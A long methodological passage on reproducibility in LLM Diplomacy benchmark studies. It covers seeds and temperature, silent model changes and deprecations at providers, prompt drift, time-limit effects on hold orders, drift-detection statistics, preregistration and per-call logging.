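Google lets developers set a seed for its Gemini models through its own library, but a forum reply to Ngyn_An, in *Consistent Output Gemini, optimize parametter for reproducible*, warns that the seed did not work with Gemini through OpenAI's library. If a Diplomacy harness uses one library for all providers, the seed in its configuration file may therefore have no effect on Gemini. Cohere, whose Command A model Duffy and colleagues also tested, makes the stronger promise that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, although later updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

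Anthropic's sampling settings are temperature, top_p and top_k, and do not include a seed. Top_p and top_k limit how many of the less likely tokens the server considers. According to the *Method* page in Anthropic's Ruby reference, temperature ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1.0, and even a temperature of 0 is not fully deterministic.

Experimenters cannot choose the temperature on many newer Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and can do so on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the restriction on Claude Opus 5 also applies to those two models. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values. Real Python, a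 programming education site, notes that some other vendors' reasoning models also reject non-default temperatures.

A service can also ignore a temperature setting without returning an error, which is harder to notice. OpenRouter forwards requests to many companies' models and provided some of the API credits for the work of Duffy and colleagues. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores a temperature of 0 sent to Claude Sonnet 5, and the game continues at the default of 1.0. The experimenter's configuration file, and possibly the published paper, will still list 0. To check for this, a team can ask each model for a random word 20 times at its lowest setting and 20 times at its highest. If the answers vary equally, the setting probably has no effect.

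Changing the temperature may also affect watermarking. Since November 2026, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 has carried a hidden statistical mark that identifies it as AI-generated, but Anthropic warns that the mark may be missing when a request uses a non-default temperature. Such marks commonly work by slightly biasing the choice of tokens. If this one does, some of the difference between Sonnet 4.6 runs at temperatures 0 and 1 might come from the watermark being absent at 0 and present at 1.

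For reasoning models, the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, may matter more than temperature. On Claude Opus 5.5, thinking is always on. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives its default effort as medium, while the default is high on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. A harness that omits the setting would compare Fable 5.1 at high effort with Opus 5.5 at medium. Setting every model to high only partly solves this, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. More thinking also takes more time, so a harness with a 30-second limit may replace more of a model's orders with holds.

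### From one call to a whole game

Small differences in single replies add up over a game. Let *d* be the chance that a repeated call, given exactly the same prompt, produces a consequential difference, meaning one that changes what another power does. A game with *N* calls then repeats in every way that matters with probability

(1 − *d*)ᴺ.

A game of 1,400 calls has about a 25% chance of repeating in full if *d* is 0.1%, and practically none if *d* is 1%. At a *d* of 0.1%, adding 350 diary calls lowers the chance to 17%, and adding 1,050 lowers it to 9%. A 1,400-call game would repeat in full 95% of the time only if no more than about one call in 27,000 differed consequentially.

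Each movement phase has 28 calls (21 for messages and 7 for orders). At 1% per call, the formula gives the games an even chance of having separated by the 69th call, which falls in Spring 1902. At 0.1%, the even chance comes at the 693rd call, in Spring 1913.

Nobody has published a value of *d* for Diplomacy, and it is hard to define. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would probably lead a reader to the same decision. However, even a harmless change in wording enters other models' prompts, so the chance of a consequential difference rises after the first change. The calculation also ignores sampling. At a normal temperature without a working seed, models choose different words from the first message, and the chance of repeating a game is practically zero.

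Experimenters can improve these odds by running the benchmark's six Devstral-Small opponents on their own deterministic server, so that only the tested model's 200 calls can vary. The chance of repeating the game is then 82% if *d* is 0.1% and 13% if *d* is 1%. If two such games differ, the first difference must have come from the tested model, provided that the harness adds no randomness.

### What to fix and what to leave random

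A team cannot make a commercial model deterministic, but it can keep its own program from adding random variation by seeding everything the harness controls. It should also run the models at a stated temperature and repeat the game.

If the experiment rotates models among the seven powers, the harness should draw the seats from a seeded random number generator and save the result. It should also use a seeded shuffle to order simultaneous messages, so that their order doesn't depend on arrival times. Alphabetical order would remove that dependence too, but it would put Austria first in every prompt, and a model might give the first message more weight. The same generator can choose which saved positions to replay, so that the experimenter doesn't pick the most dramatic ones by hand.

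Time limits are harder to control because their effect depends on server load. A token limit would at least be the same in every run, although the harness would still need a long time limit for calls that never return.

Some systems also carry information from one game to the next. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong et al., 2024) describes a Diplomacy agent that stores experiences from games against copies of itself and retrieves similar ones when it plans. The agent can keep learning during testing, so its second test game would not be a replicate of the first unless the experimenter restored the same memory before each game.

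Different replicates should use different seeds, and the team should publish the list. If the locally run opponents had the same seed in all 20 games, they would send the same opening messages every time, and the experiment would show how the tested model responds to one particular opening. Two tested models can use the same list, so that both face the same opening messages in game 7, for instance. This makes the comparison only slightly fairer, because the opponents' behavior changes once they read France's messages.

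The choice of temperature is debatable. Temperature 0 removes sampling noise, so a repeated game follows the earlier one for longer and the effects of a prompt change are easier to identify. This makes it useful for finding bugs in a harness.

Temperature 0 has a serious drawback for measuring behavior, because it replaces a model's range of choices with its single most likely one. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model has a 40% chance of breaking a promise in some position, and that the choice depends on one token. The temperature formula raises the odds between two options to the power 1/*T*, so the chance of betrayal falls to 21% at *T* = 0.3 and to zero at *T* = 0. A second model with a 60% chance of betrayal at *T* = 1 would always betray at *T* = 0, so the real gap of 20 points would look like a gap of 100. Real decisions usually depend on many tokens, so the distortion will be less extreme,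 but betrayal rates at temperature 0 and temperature 1 still measure different things.

Temperature 0 can also make a small sample look larger than it is, because twenty games that share most of their opening moves contain less information than twenty independent ones. It makes retries less useful too. If a model writes an illegal order and the harness resends the same prompt, the model will probably repeat the mistake and the unit will hold.

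The default temperature is usually closer to what people encounter when they use a model, and some current models allow no other setting. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, only runs at 1.0, so setting the other models in a comparison to 0 would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the temperature. The default therefore seems the better choice for claims about how commercial models behave, as long as the team records its value, because a provider can change its defaults, as Anthropic did with effort. An entry in the methods section could read "Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic API, temperature 1.0 (not adjustable), effort high". If a model accepts other temperatures, a smaller set of games at a second value would show whether the conclusion depends on the setting.

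Published Diplomacy work does not always report sampling temperature. Duffy and colleagues give a temperature for their judges but not for the models that play the game. Anyone repeating the benchmark has to look for the value in the released code and should check whether each provider applied it. The players' temperature matters more than the judges' because it affects both the average betrayal rate and how much that rate varies between games.

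### Running open-weight models locally

A team that needs exact repetition can download a model and run it on its own machines. Thinking Machines Lab released its kernels and an example that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how that work was used to add deterministic replies to SGLang, another such program. The team still has to keep the same GPU type and software versions, because a new version's numbers can differ from the old version's even if they are the same on every run. Duffy and colleagues found that a 24-billion-parameter model can run on consumer hardware, so a small team could run a deterministic server for six copies of Devstral-Small.

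A fully local game is also a good test of the harness. The team plays one game with all seven powers on the local server, then repeats it with the same seeds and compares the two logs, which should match exactly. If they don't, the first mismatch shows where the program lets in uncontrolled variation, for example by handling messages in order of arrival or through a time-out. Finding this fault with free local models is much cheaper than finding it after 20 games with a commercial model.

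Local runs provide little evidence of how commercial models behave. Two identical games between copies of Devstral-Small do not show how much GPT or Claude would vary from game to game, or whether either would keep its promises. The team can't install deterministic kernels on a provider's servers, so it can only estimate that variation by repeating games with the commercial model. Even when a company's model has open weights, as Qwen3 does, local results may differ from hosted ones because the hosting company may use different software, batch sizes and GPUs.

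## Detecting silent changes in a commercial model

Repeating games shows how much a commercial model's behavior varies, but only if the model stays the same throughout. An experiment can last for weeks, and in that time the provider may replace the weights, alter the software that runs them or change a default setting while the harness keeps calling the same model name. Researchers call the resulting change in behavior model drift.

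In an early study of the problem, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) ran versions of ChatGPT through several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that this method takes thousands of queries and that the versions were openly different releases. The study is therefore evidence about what users get when a provider replaces one release with the next. Newer audits test whether providers also change a model without changing its name.

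### Names that come to mean another model

Providers often sell a model under both an alias, such as "gpt-4o", and a dated snapshot name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The provider may change the model behind the alias, but the snapshot is meant to stay fixed.

According to Google's changelog, the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Experimenters can expect such changes from a name containing "latest", but Google also redirects names with a version number. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

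Requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the lowest betrayal rate in the work of Duffy and colleagues, also now go to another model. In September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had used them before, but promised to keep serving them "until further notice". It announced their deprecation 45 days later. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, requests for gemini-2.5-flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since December 1, and requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The replacements also use a different setting for thinking and no longer support the old sampling settings. Returning an error for the old name would be safer, because a team that repeats the benchmark under that name could publish another model's betrayal rate as that of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

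A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same either. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that Google silently redirected the March 25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May 6 one, except on its Vertex cloud service. One forum post is weak evidence, but the changelog shows that Google did the same with other previews.

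Some model names no longer contain a date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" for Claude Opus 4.5 but only "claude-opus-5-5" for Claude Opus 5.5, so readers of a log that records the newer name have no date to check.

### Faults and changes in the serving software

A snapshot fixes a model's weights but not the infrastructure the provider runs them on. In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, reports that one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and another affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku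 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had problems for 56.5 hours.

Anthropic blamed only the bugs and, in a passage Willison quotes, denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Whatever the cause, a harness that requested the dated snapshot of Sonnet 4 that August received some faulty replies, all labeled with the correct model name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. If they had struck at random, an agent playing France that made 200 calls in a benchmark game would have received about 32 faulty replies. Anthropic took weeks to find the cause, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problem first looked like normal variation.

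### Hosts, routers and resellers

Several companies may host the same open-weights model, and a router such as OpenRouter can send one request to one host and the next to another, even when the model's name and version stay the same. The hosts may run the model at different numerical precision, because storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization) makes the model cheaper to run but changes its answers.

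Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how far hosts differ. Their main test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, with ten answers per prompt on average. They collected answers from the host and from the weights that Meta had published, and then counted how many positions in each pair of answers to the same prompt matched. The test statistic is

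distance = (average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, answers match as often across the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. If answers match in 9 places on average within each set but in only 7 across the sets, the distance is 9 + 9 − 14 = 4. Shuffling the answers between the sets many times shows how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

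In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test caught a typical change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (a model as served by one company) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that affect the output.

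One of those two, Fireworks AI, disclosed semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new request resembles an old one. In a Diplomacy experiment, this would make replicates look more alike than they are, which is worse than a small loss of precision.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. It applies the test of Gao and colleagues to three of these APIs and finds that the GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini sold by one reseller gave answers statistically distinct from OpenAI's own on two question sets. A hobbyist who buys cheap access from a reseller to run more games could be studying the wrong model.

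### Defaults and hidden instructions

A changed setting can change how a model plays, even with the same weights on the same server. For example, Anthropic set different effort defaults for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. *Google has published the official gemini-3.8-flash spec sheet* (2026), from the reseller APIYI, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash returns an error if a program requests "minimal" thinking through Google's own interface. Through the OpenAI-compatible interface, the same request succeeds but has no effect on the model's thinking. APIYI tells customers to check code written for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

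Providers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. All three involved the chatbot on X, so they are not evidence that API customers received modified prompts.

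### How often endpoints change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the single letter "x" and requested one token along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of its top candidates. These numbers vary slightly because of rounding on shared servers, so the researchers averaged 24 hourly readings and compared the average with that of the next 24. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level.

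The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weights models. The researchers asked four companies about early cases. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the two that replied, Nebius AI, acknowledged making changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change. At least one flagged case looks harmless, because the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

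Several of the flagged endpoints served models that Duffy and colleagues had tested: Grok 4 at xAI, Llama 4 Maverick at Lambda, DeepSeek-R1-0528 at Crusoe and GPT-4o at Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's own gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and its other 18 monitored endpoints showed no change between June and December 2025. For a team that needs GPT-4o to stay unchanged, the results favor buying it from OpenAI rather than Azure, although four Azure endpoints are a small sample.

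If an endpoint changes at a steady rate of 0.86 times a year, it has about a 6% chance of changing during a four-week experiment. Duffy and colleagues published scores for 12 models, all playing against Devstral-Small. If a team ran those 13 models for four weeks on endpoints like the monitored ones, the chance of at least one changing would be about 58%. The chance depends heavily on the host, since Chauvin and colleagues found 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at Fireworks and none at OpenAI.

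### The 2025 model list in December 2026

Duffy and colleagues list two dozen models, some as dated snapshots ("gpt-4.1-2025-04-14") and others by bare names ("o3", "gpt-4o", "grok-4"). A bare name does more harm when it could refer to more versions. OpenAI's deprecations page lists one snapshot of o3, from April 16, 2025, so that name is nearly unambiguous. GPT-4o has had three snapshots, from May, August and November 2024. A user in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, says the "gpt-4o" alias refers to the August version. Duffy and colleagues probably used that version, but they do not confirm it for either the player or the judge.

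The Diplomacy paper also tests two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 2025-05-06 and 2025-06-05, which are easy to mistake for one date in two notations. Its persuasion experiment ranks "Gemini-2.5-Pro" among the two most persuasive models without specifying the release. Users treated the two releases as different models. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice*, one user objected that moving to the June release would mean rerunning baselines at a cost of thousands of dollars, and Google postponed the May release's shutdown. According to LLM Gateway's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (06-05)*, the June release has been unavailable on Vertex since July 15, 2025, weeks before the Diplomacy paper appeared.

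Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's notices give the following dates for the commercial models.

| Model in the 2025 work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Retired February 19, 2026; requests fail |
| Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Retired June 15, 2026; requests fail |
| o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| o3, o3-pro | Available until December 11, 2026 |
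| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Available until January 14, 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | Old names lead to newer models since December 1, 2026 |

The benchmark's top scorer, o3, will therefore become unavailable within days. Researchers can score new games with the original judge until mid-January, or later if OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity, which it says may be possible in some cases. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies when it retires a model. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again eventually. Of the four models with published betrayal rates, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and Mistral-Small have open weights, so a team could still run them on its own servers.

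Notice periods are short compared with the time it takes to publish and repeat a study. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but its page lists three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Preview models may get only two weeks. Teams can check these dates before choosing a model. OpenAI includes an optional shutdown date in the model data that a program can request, and Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for each model, such as November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. The dates apply only to the provider's own service, and Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own schedule for Claude.

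### Six opponents that can change too

If the host of Devstral-Small changed the model halfway through a benchmark experiment, France would face six changed opponents from then on, and its betrayal rate could shift even though the model playing France had stayed the same. This risk is realistic because one of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues flagged was in a hosted version of Devstral-Small. That was the May 2025 release, which preceded the July release that Duffy and colleagues used.

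Games with seven different commercial models are more vulnerable to silent changes, because a change in any one model affects all the other players. At the audit's average rate, the chance that at least one of seven endpoints changes within four weeks is about 37%. Running the opponents locally removes most of this risk. A team that has to use hosted opponents should monitor them as closely as the model under test.

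### Reducing the damage

The team should request a snapshot wherever one exists and store the model identifier returned with every reply. If the identifier differs from the expected one, the harness should stop the game. This catches a redirection that the provider reports, but it would not have caught Anthropic's bugs. If requests go through a router, the team should fix the host and the precision and turn off fallback to other hosts. It is better for a game to stop because its host is down than to continue with two versions of the model alternating as Italy. The team should also check the harness's time limit. From December 15, 2026, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which it warns may think longer on complex tasks. This could push more orders past the limit.

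The order of the games matters just as much. Suppose a team plays 20 games with prompt A and then 20 with prompt B, and the model breaks 40% of its promises under either prompt. If the provider changes something after game 20 that raises the rate to 50%, the team will measure 40% for A and 50% for B and wrongly attribute the difference to the prompt. If the team alternates the prompts instead, each has ten games before the change and ten after, and both rates are 45%. Even if the change comes after game 15, the rates are 46% and 46.5%.

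When comparing models, the team can also alternate between them instead of finishing all 20 games for one model before starting the next. It can play one game with every model, then a second with every model, and so on. It should shuffle the order within each round so that no model always plays at the busiest hour. Alternating protects the comparison, but the absolute figure of 45% still describes neither version of the model.

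### A repeated check on saved positions

To detect a change, the team can save several positions from early games with their complete prompts, and send those same prompts before the first game, halfway through the series and after the last game. Duffy and colleagues already replay single phases 30 to 120 times to compare prompts, so their harness can do this.

A useful measure is the attack rate, the share of answers in which France orders a move into the territory of a neighbor with whom it has a pact. A program can calculate it from the orders without a judge. Suppose France attacks in 40 of 100 answers before the experiment, in 43 halfway through and in 58 at the end. Chance alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more between two samples of 100 only about 1% of the time. Because the team has compared two later dates with the first, a fair threshold is 2.5% for each comparison, and the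 final result falls below it. The three-point gap at the halfway mark could easily be due to chance.

A team should know in advance how small a shift its check can detect. If *p* is the attack rate and *n* is the number of answers on each date, the smallest shift that a single comparison will catch 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is approximately

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For an attack rate of 40%, this gives:

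| Answers per date | Smallest shift reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 50 | 27 points |
| 100 | 19 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,500 | 5 points |

One hundred answers per date are thus enough to detect a large change but not a modest one. If the attack rate rose from 40% to 50%, the check would miss it about seven times in ten. Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. If a bug like Anthropic's affected 16% of requests and removed the attack from every affected answer, the rate would fall only from 40% to 33.6%, and the team would need nearly 900 answers per date to detect that reliably. When the check finds no change, the team should therefore report the size of shift it rules out, such as "no shift of 20 points or more".

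Sensitivity also depends on which positions the team saves. Suppose an update multiplies the odds of attacking by 1.5. In a position where France attacks half the time, the rate rises by 10 points. Where France attacks 5% of the time, it rises by only about 2 points, which is harder to detect even after allowing for the smaller random variation at low rates. The best positions to save are therefore those where the model's answers are split about evenly. Five positions with 20 answers each are also better than one with 100, because an update might affect how the model treats Italy but not England. The team should compare each position with itself across dates.

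Chauvin and colleagues extend the same idea in their 2026 method. They look for very short prompts on which a model's two best first tokens are almost tied, by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different answers. If an update raises one tied token's score by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51% at temperature 1 but from 50% to 99% at temperature 0.01, so a few repeated requests at the low temperature will reveal the change. They found such prompts for most of the 131 live endpoints they tested, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. However, it needs a low temperature, and Anthropic's API version of October 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model, while Google has deprecated it.

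The log-probability method is cheaper still, but it only works where a provider returns log-probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did in 2025. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, against $146 for the test of Gao and colleagues. In experiments with small models, it also detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand. Because it is so sensitive, many changes it detects will not affect how France treats Italy, so it cannot replace the saved positions. It works best as a trigger for an extra round of the position check, which shows whether play has changed and roughly when.

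The check takes 300 calls, in three rounds of 100 answers, while the tested model makes 4,000 calls in 20 benchmark games. The team should decide before the first game what it will do if the check detects a change. A sensible rule is to report the games before and after the change as separate batches. If the team alternated between the two prompts or models it is comparing, each batch will include both, and the team can see whether the gap between them appears in both batches.

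## Freezing prompts and keeping a complete log

Results can shift during an experiment even if the provider changes nothing, because the experimenters keep editing what they send to the model. Prompt drift is any change in the instructions or context between runs that the team treats as comparable. A team can prevent most of it, and can reconstruct the rest later if it saved every prompt.

### How prompts drift

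Most drift starts with a reasonable repair. For example, a model puts quotation marks inside a message, which breaks the JSON (the structured text format that the harness reads) and crashes the game. Someone adds a line to the prompt, and the series continues. The prompts that Duffy and colleagues print appear to contain several such repairs. The diary prompt ends with a reminder to use only single quotation marks inside the text, and the order prompt explains how to name the coast when a fleet enters Spain, Bulgaria or St. Petersburg. If a team adds the coast rule after game 8, the later games will probably have fewer illegal orders, and perhaps a lower betrayal rate.

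A repair can also favor one model. Stricter format rules help the model that kept breaking the format, but they may hold back the others. One of the lessons Duffy lists from building the game is that structured outputs hamper models' creativity and performance.

Tuning prompts more for some models than for others has a larger effect. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Duffy reports that a more aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a strong one, while Claude Sonnet 4 already played well with basic instructions. In a chart of 20-game results with the models playing France, o3 leads overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 is the best model without optimized prompts. If a team spent a week on GPT-5's prompt and left Claude's alone, its ranking would partly reflect that difference in tuning.

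Each model also writes part of its own next prompt, because the harness feeds its goals, ratings and diary back to it. If France writes "eliminate Italy" among its goals in 1903, that line will be in its prompt again in 1904. Replicates should differ in this text, since it is part of the game, but the rules for how much of it comes back are part of the protocol. The printed template has a heading for "recent" diary entries but doesn't specify how many to include. A team that raised the number from five to ten would give every model a longer record of past promises without changing the instructions.

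### Three rewrites of one prompt

Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts three times because the models kept ordering their units to hold. The table shows sample wording from each version and the share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds.

| Prompt | Sample wording | Hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Avoid passive hold moves" | 58.9% |
| V1 | "Support YOUR OWN attacks first" | 45.8% |
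| V2 | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| V3 | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" | 24.1% |

With V3, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves and about a tenth were supports or convoys. The success rate of move orders also rose with each version for all models.

The effect on winning was also large. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the baseline prompts and 9 of 10 with V3. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if the prompt made no difference. There are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 games into two sets of ten, and in 1,826 of them (1.0%) the baseline set gets three or fewer of the 12 wins. Counting the equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p of about 0.02.

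That is good evidence of a difference, but it is weaker than it looks because V3 was the third rewrite. If the team compared the win rates of all three with the baseline, a cautious threshold would be 0.05 / 3 = 0.017, which this result narrowly misses. The 95% intervals are also wide, about 11% to 60% for the baseline and 60% to 98% for V3. France captured nearly twice as many supply centers with V3, and Mistral-Small's holds fell with every version, so the rewriting almost certainly changed how the models played, but ten games per prompt are too few to show by how much. Duffy and colleagues do not state whether the other six powers received V3 or the baseline prompts, and France would face a much harder game if its neighbors also had V3.

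They publish no betrayal rates by prompt version, though the wording bears directly on whether a power keeps its promises. V1 places a power's own attacks above its allies' moves, so if France has promised to support Germany, it is instructed to break the promise whenever its own attack needs the same unit. V3 goes further by requiring the model to state the number of centers it will capture, which "must be >0". Once the powers have taken the twelve neutral centers, every capture takes a center from another power, so a France at peace with all its neighbors could not fill in that line without planning to attack one of them.

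The baseline prompts are milder but not neutral. They include the instruction to "Expand aggressively", the goal of 18 centers, and the line "Nothing else will do". The 51.2% betrayal rate therefore reflects both Kimi-K2 and that prompt. A team that wants to attribute it to Kimi-K2 alone should run the same games without those lines and compare the rates.

Smaller prompt changes matter as well. Duffy and colleagues replayed single phases with Devstral-Small in every seat and found three changes that made more orders succeed: repeating the list of possible moves in short form, explaining support orders with twelve examples, and leaving the history of earlier orders out of the order prompt. The third change may also make a model retaliate less, since the order history is where France, for example, can see that Italy attacked it last spring, but Duffy and colleagues measured only whether orders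 succeeded.

### Time limits and default orders

The harness rules shape behavior as much as the prompt does, and the time limit is the clearest example. One call produces all of a power's orders for a phase, so a single reply that misses the 30-second limit can leave every unit holding, which looks the same on the board as cautious play.

If *h* is the share of holds a model chooses and *t* is the share of order calls that end in default holds, then

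observed share of holds = *h* + *t*(1 − *h*).

The published shares do not separate the holds a model wrote from those the harness inserted by default. Mistral-Small held 45.8% of the time with V1 and 40.8% with V2. If it had chosen to hold 40.8% of the time with both prompts, default holds on 8.4% of the V1 calls would have produced the whole gap (0.408 + 0.084 × 0.592 = 0.458). There is no sign that this happened, and time-outs could hardly explain the much larger drop to 24.1%.

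Default silence distorts diplomacy too. If Italy asks France for help and the server is busy, Italy receives no answer and may rate France as unfriendly in its diary. The 30-second limit also favors quick models by making speed part of the measured skill. Every praises Claude Sonnet 4 for completing phases quickly.

It is better to handle a provider's failure differently from a model's mistake. If the provider returns an error or no reply, the harness should pause the game and resend the call later. If the model returns an illegal order, the harness can retry a set number of times and then insert a hold. The team should write down how these retries work, because resending the same prompt only samples the model again, while adding the error message changes the prompt and gives the model a hint. Whichever method the team uses, it should report the holds the model chose separately from those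 the harness inserted.

### Freezing the protocol

The team should start by giving every prompt template a version number and a hash. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing a single character produces a different code. Before each game, the harness can compare the hashes with a saved list and stop if any differ.

Hashing the template files misses some prompt changes because the program writes much of the prompt, including the description of the board. A code change that lists enemy units in a different order alters every prompt but not the templates. To catch such changes, the team can save about five positions, have the harness build the complete prompts for them without calling any model, and hash the results. This test also detects changes caused by a new version of the game engine. The judge's prompts need the same test.

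A prompt quoted in a paper may differ from the one the models received, so it can't replace a log of the exact text. Duffy and colleagues quote V3 as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", while Every prints "HOLDS = ZERO PERCENT WIN RATE". An editor probably spelled out the number, but readers can't tell from the two texts which version the models received.

Next, the team should write down its analysis before the main run and put a dated copy somewhere it cannot alter, such as a public registry. Researchers call this preregistration. A plan for a betrayal study could be short:

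- **Claim:** playing France against six copies of Devstral-Small, model A breaks a larger share of its neutrality promises than model B.
- **Games:** 20 per model, alternating between the two.
- **Main measure:** broken neutrality promises divided by all neutrality promises, calculated per game and then averaged.
- **Rejected orders:** the team counts promises that failed because of an illegal order separately.
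- **Exclusions:** the team drops a game only if the provider is down for more than 24 hours, and lists every game it drops.

The plan matters because a Diplomacy game can be analyzed in many ways: by four types of promise, by neighbor, by early or late years, and with different treatments of illegal orders. If two models behave identically and a team makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Exploring the data is still worthwhile if the team labels it as exploration and tests what it finds on new games. Duffy and colleagues, for example, noticed that other powers rated o3 more warmly than Kimi-K2, suspected that good relations were holding o3 back, and ran new games without messages to check.

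The team should also keep its tuning games out of the results. Suppose a team tries four prompts for ten games each, and the model's true win rate is 50% with all of them. The best of the four will win 6.6 of its ten games on average, by luck. If the team publishes those games as its result, it reports a gain that does not exist. The model would win about five of ten new games with the chosen prompt. Duffy and colleagues do not say whether they settled the wording before running the ten V3 games.

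Prompts should also be tuned equally for every model. The simplest way is to use the same untuned prompt for all of them. If a team wants each model to play its best, it can set a fixed limit on tuning, such as three rewrites and ten trial games per model, and publish the results with both the untuned and the tuned prompts.

The last step is to repeat the main comparison under several paraphrased prompts. A paraphrase keeps every rule and instruction but changes the words. "Try to gain territory quickly" is a paraphrase of "Expand aggressively", while "Play to win" is a different instruction and belongs in a separate experiment. A team could play four games per model with each of five paraphrases instead of 20 games with one prompt. The invented betrayal rates below illustrate what this can reveal.

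| Paraphrase | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 16 points |
| 2 | 46% | 35% | 11 points |
| 3 | 52% | 36% | 16 points |
| 4 | 38% | 41% | −3 points |
| 5 | 49% | 34% | 15 points |
| Average | 47% | 36% | 11 points |

A team that used only the first wording would report a gap of 16 points, while one that used only the fourth would report none. Four games per cell are too few to interpret any single row, and the fourth wording's result may be due to chance. The average is a fairer estimate of the difference between the models, and the spread is a reason not to read much into any one prompt. The team should write all the paraphrases before the main run, give both models the same ones, and change only the tested power's prompt, since changing the other prompts would also change the opponents' behavior.

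### What to log

The log should contain everything needed to work out why a unit did what it did. For each call, that means:

- the full input as sent and the full output as received
- the model name requested and the identifier returned, which can reveal a redirection
- the settings, including those left at their defaults
- the time sent, the time taken and every retry
- the token counts

The harness should save each reply before parsing it, because the team will want to read any reply that crashes the program.

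Here is an invented record of one call. France has promised Germany that the French army in Picardy will support the German army's move from Ruhr to Belgium.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Call | Game 07, Fall 1908, France, orders |
| Template | orders-v1, hash 3b1e… |
| Input | full text as sent, hash c07a… |
| Model requested | claude-opus-5-5 |
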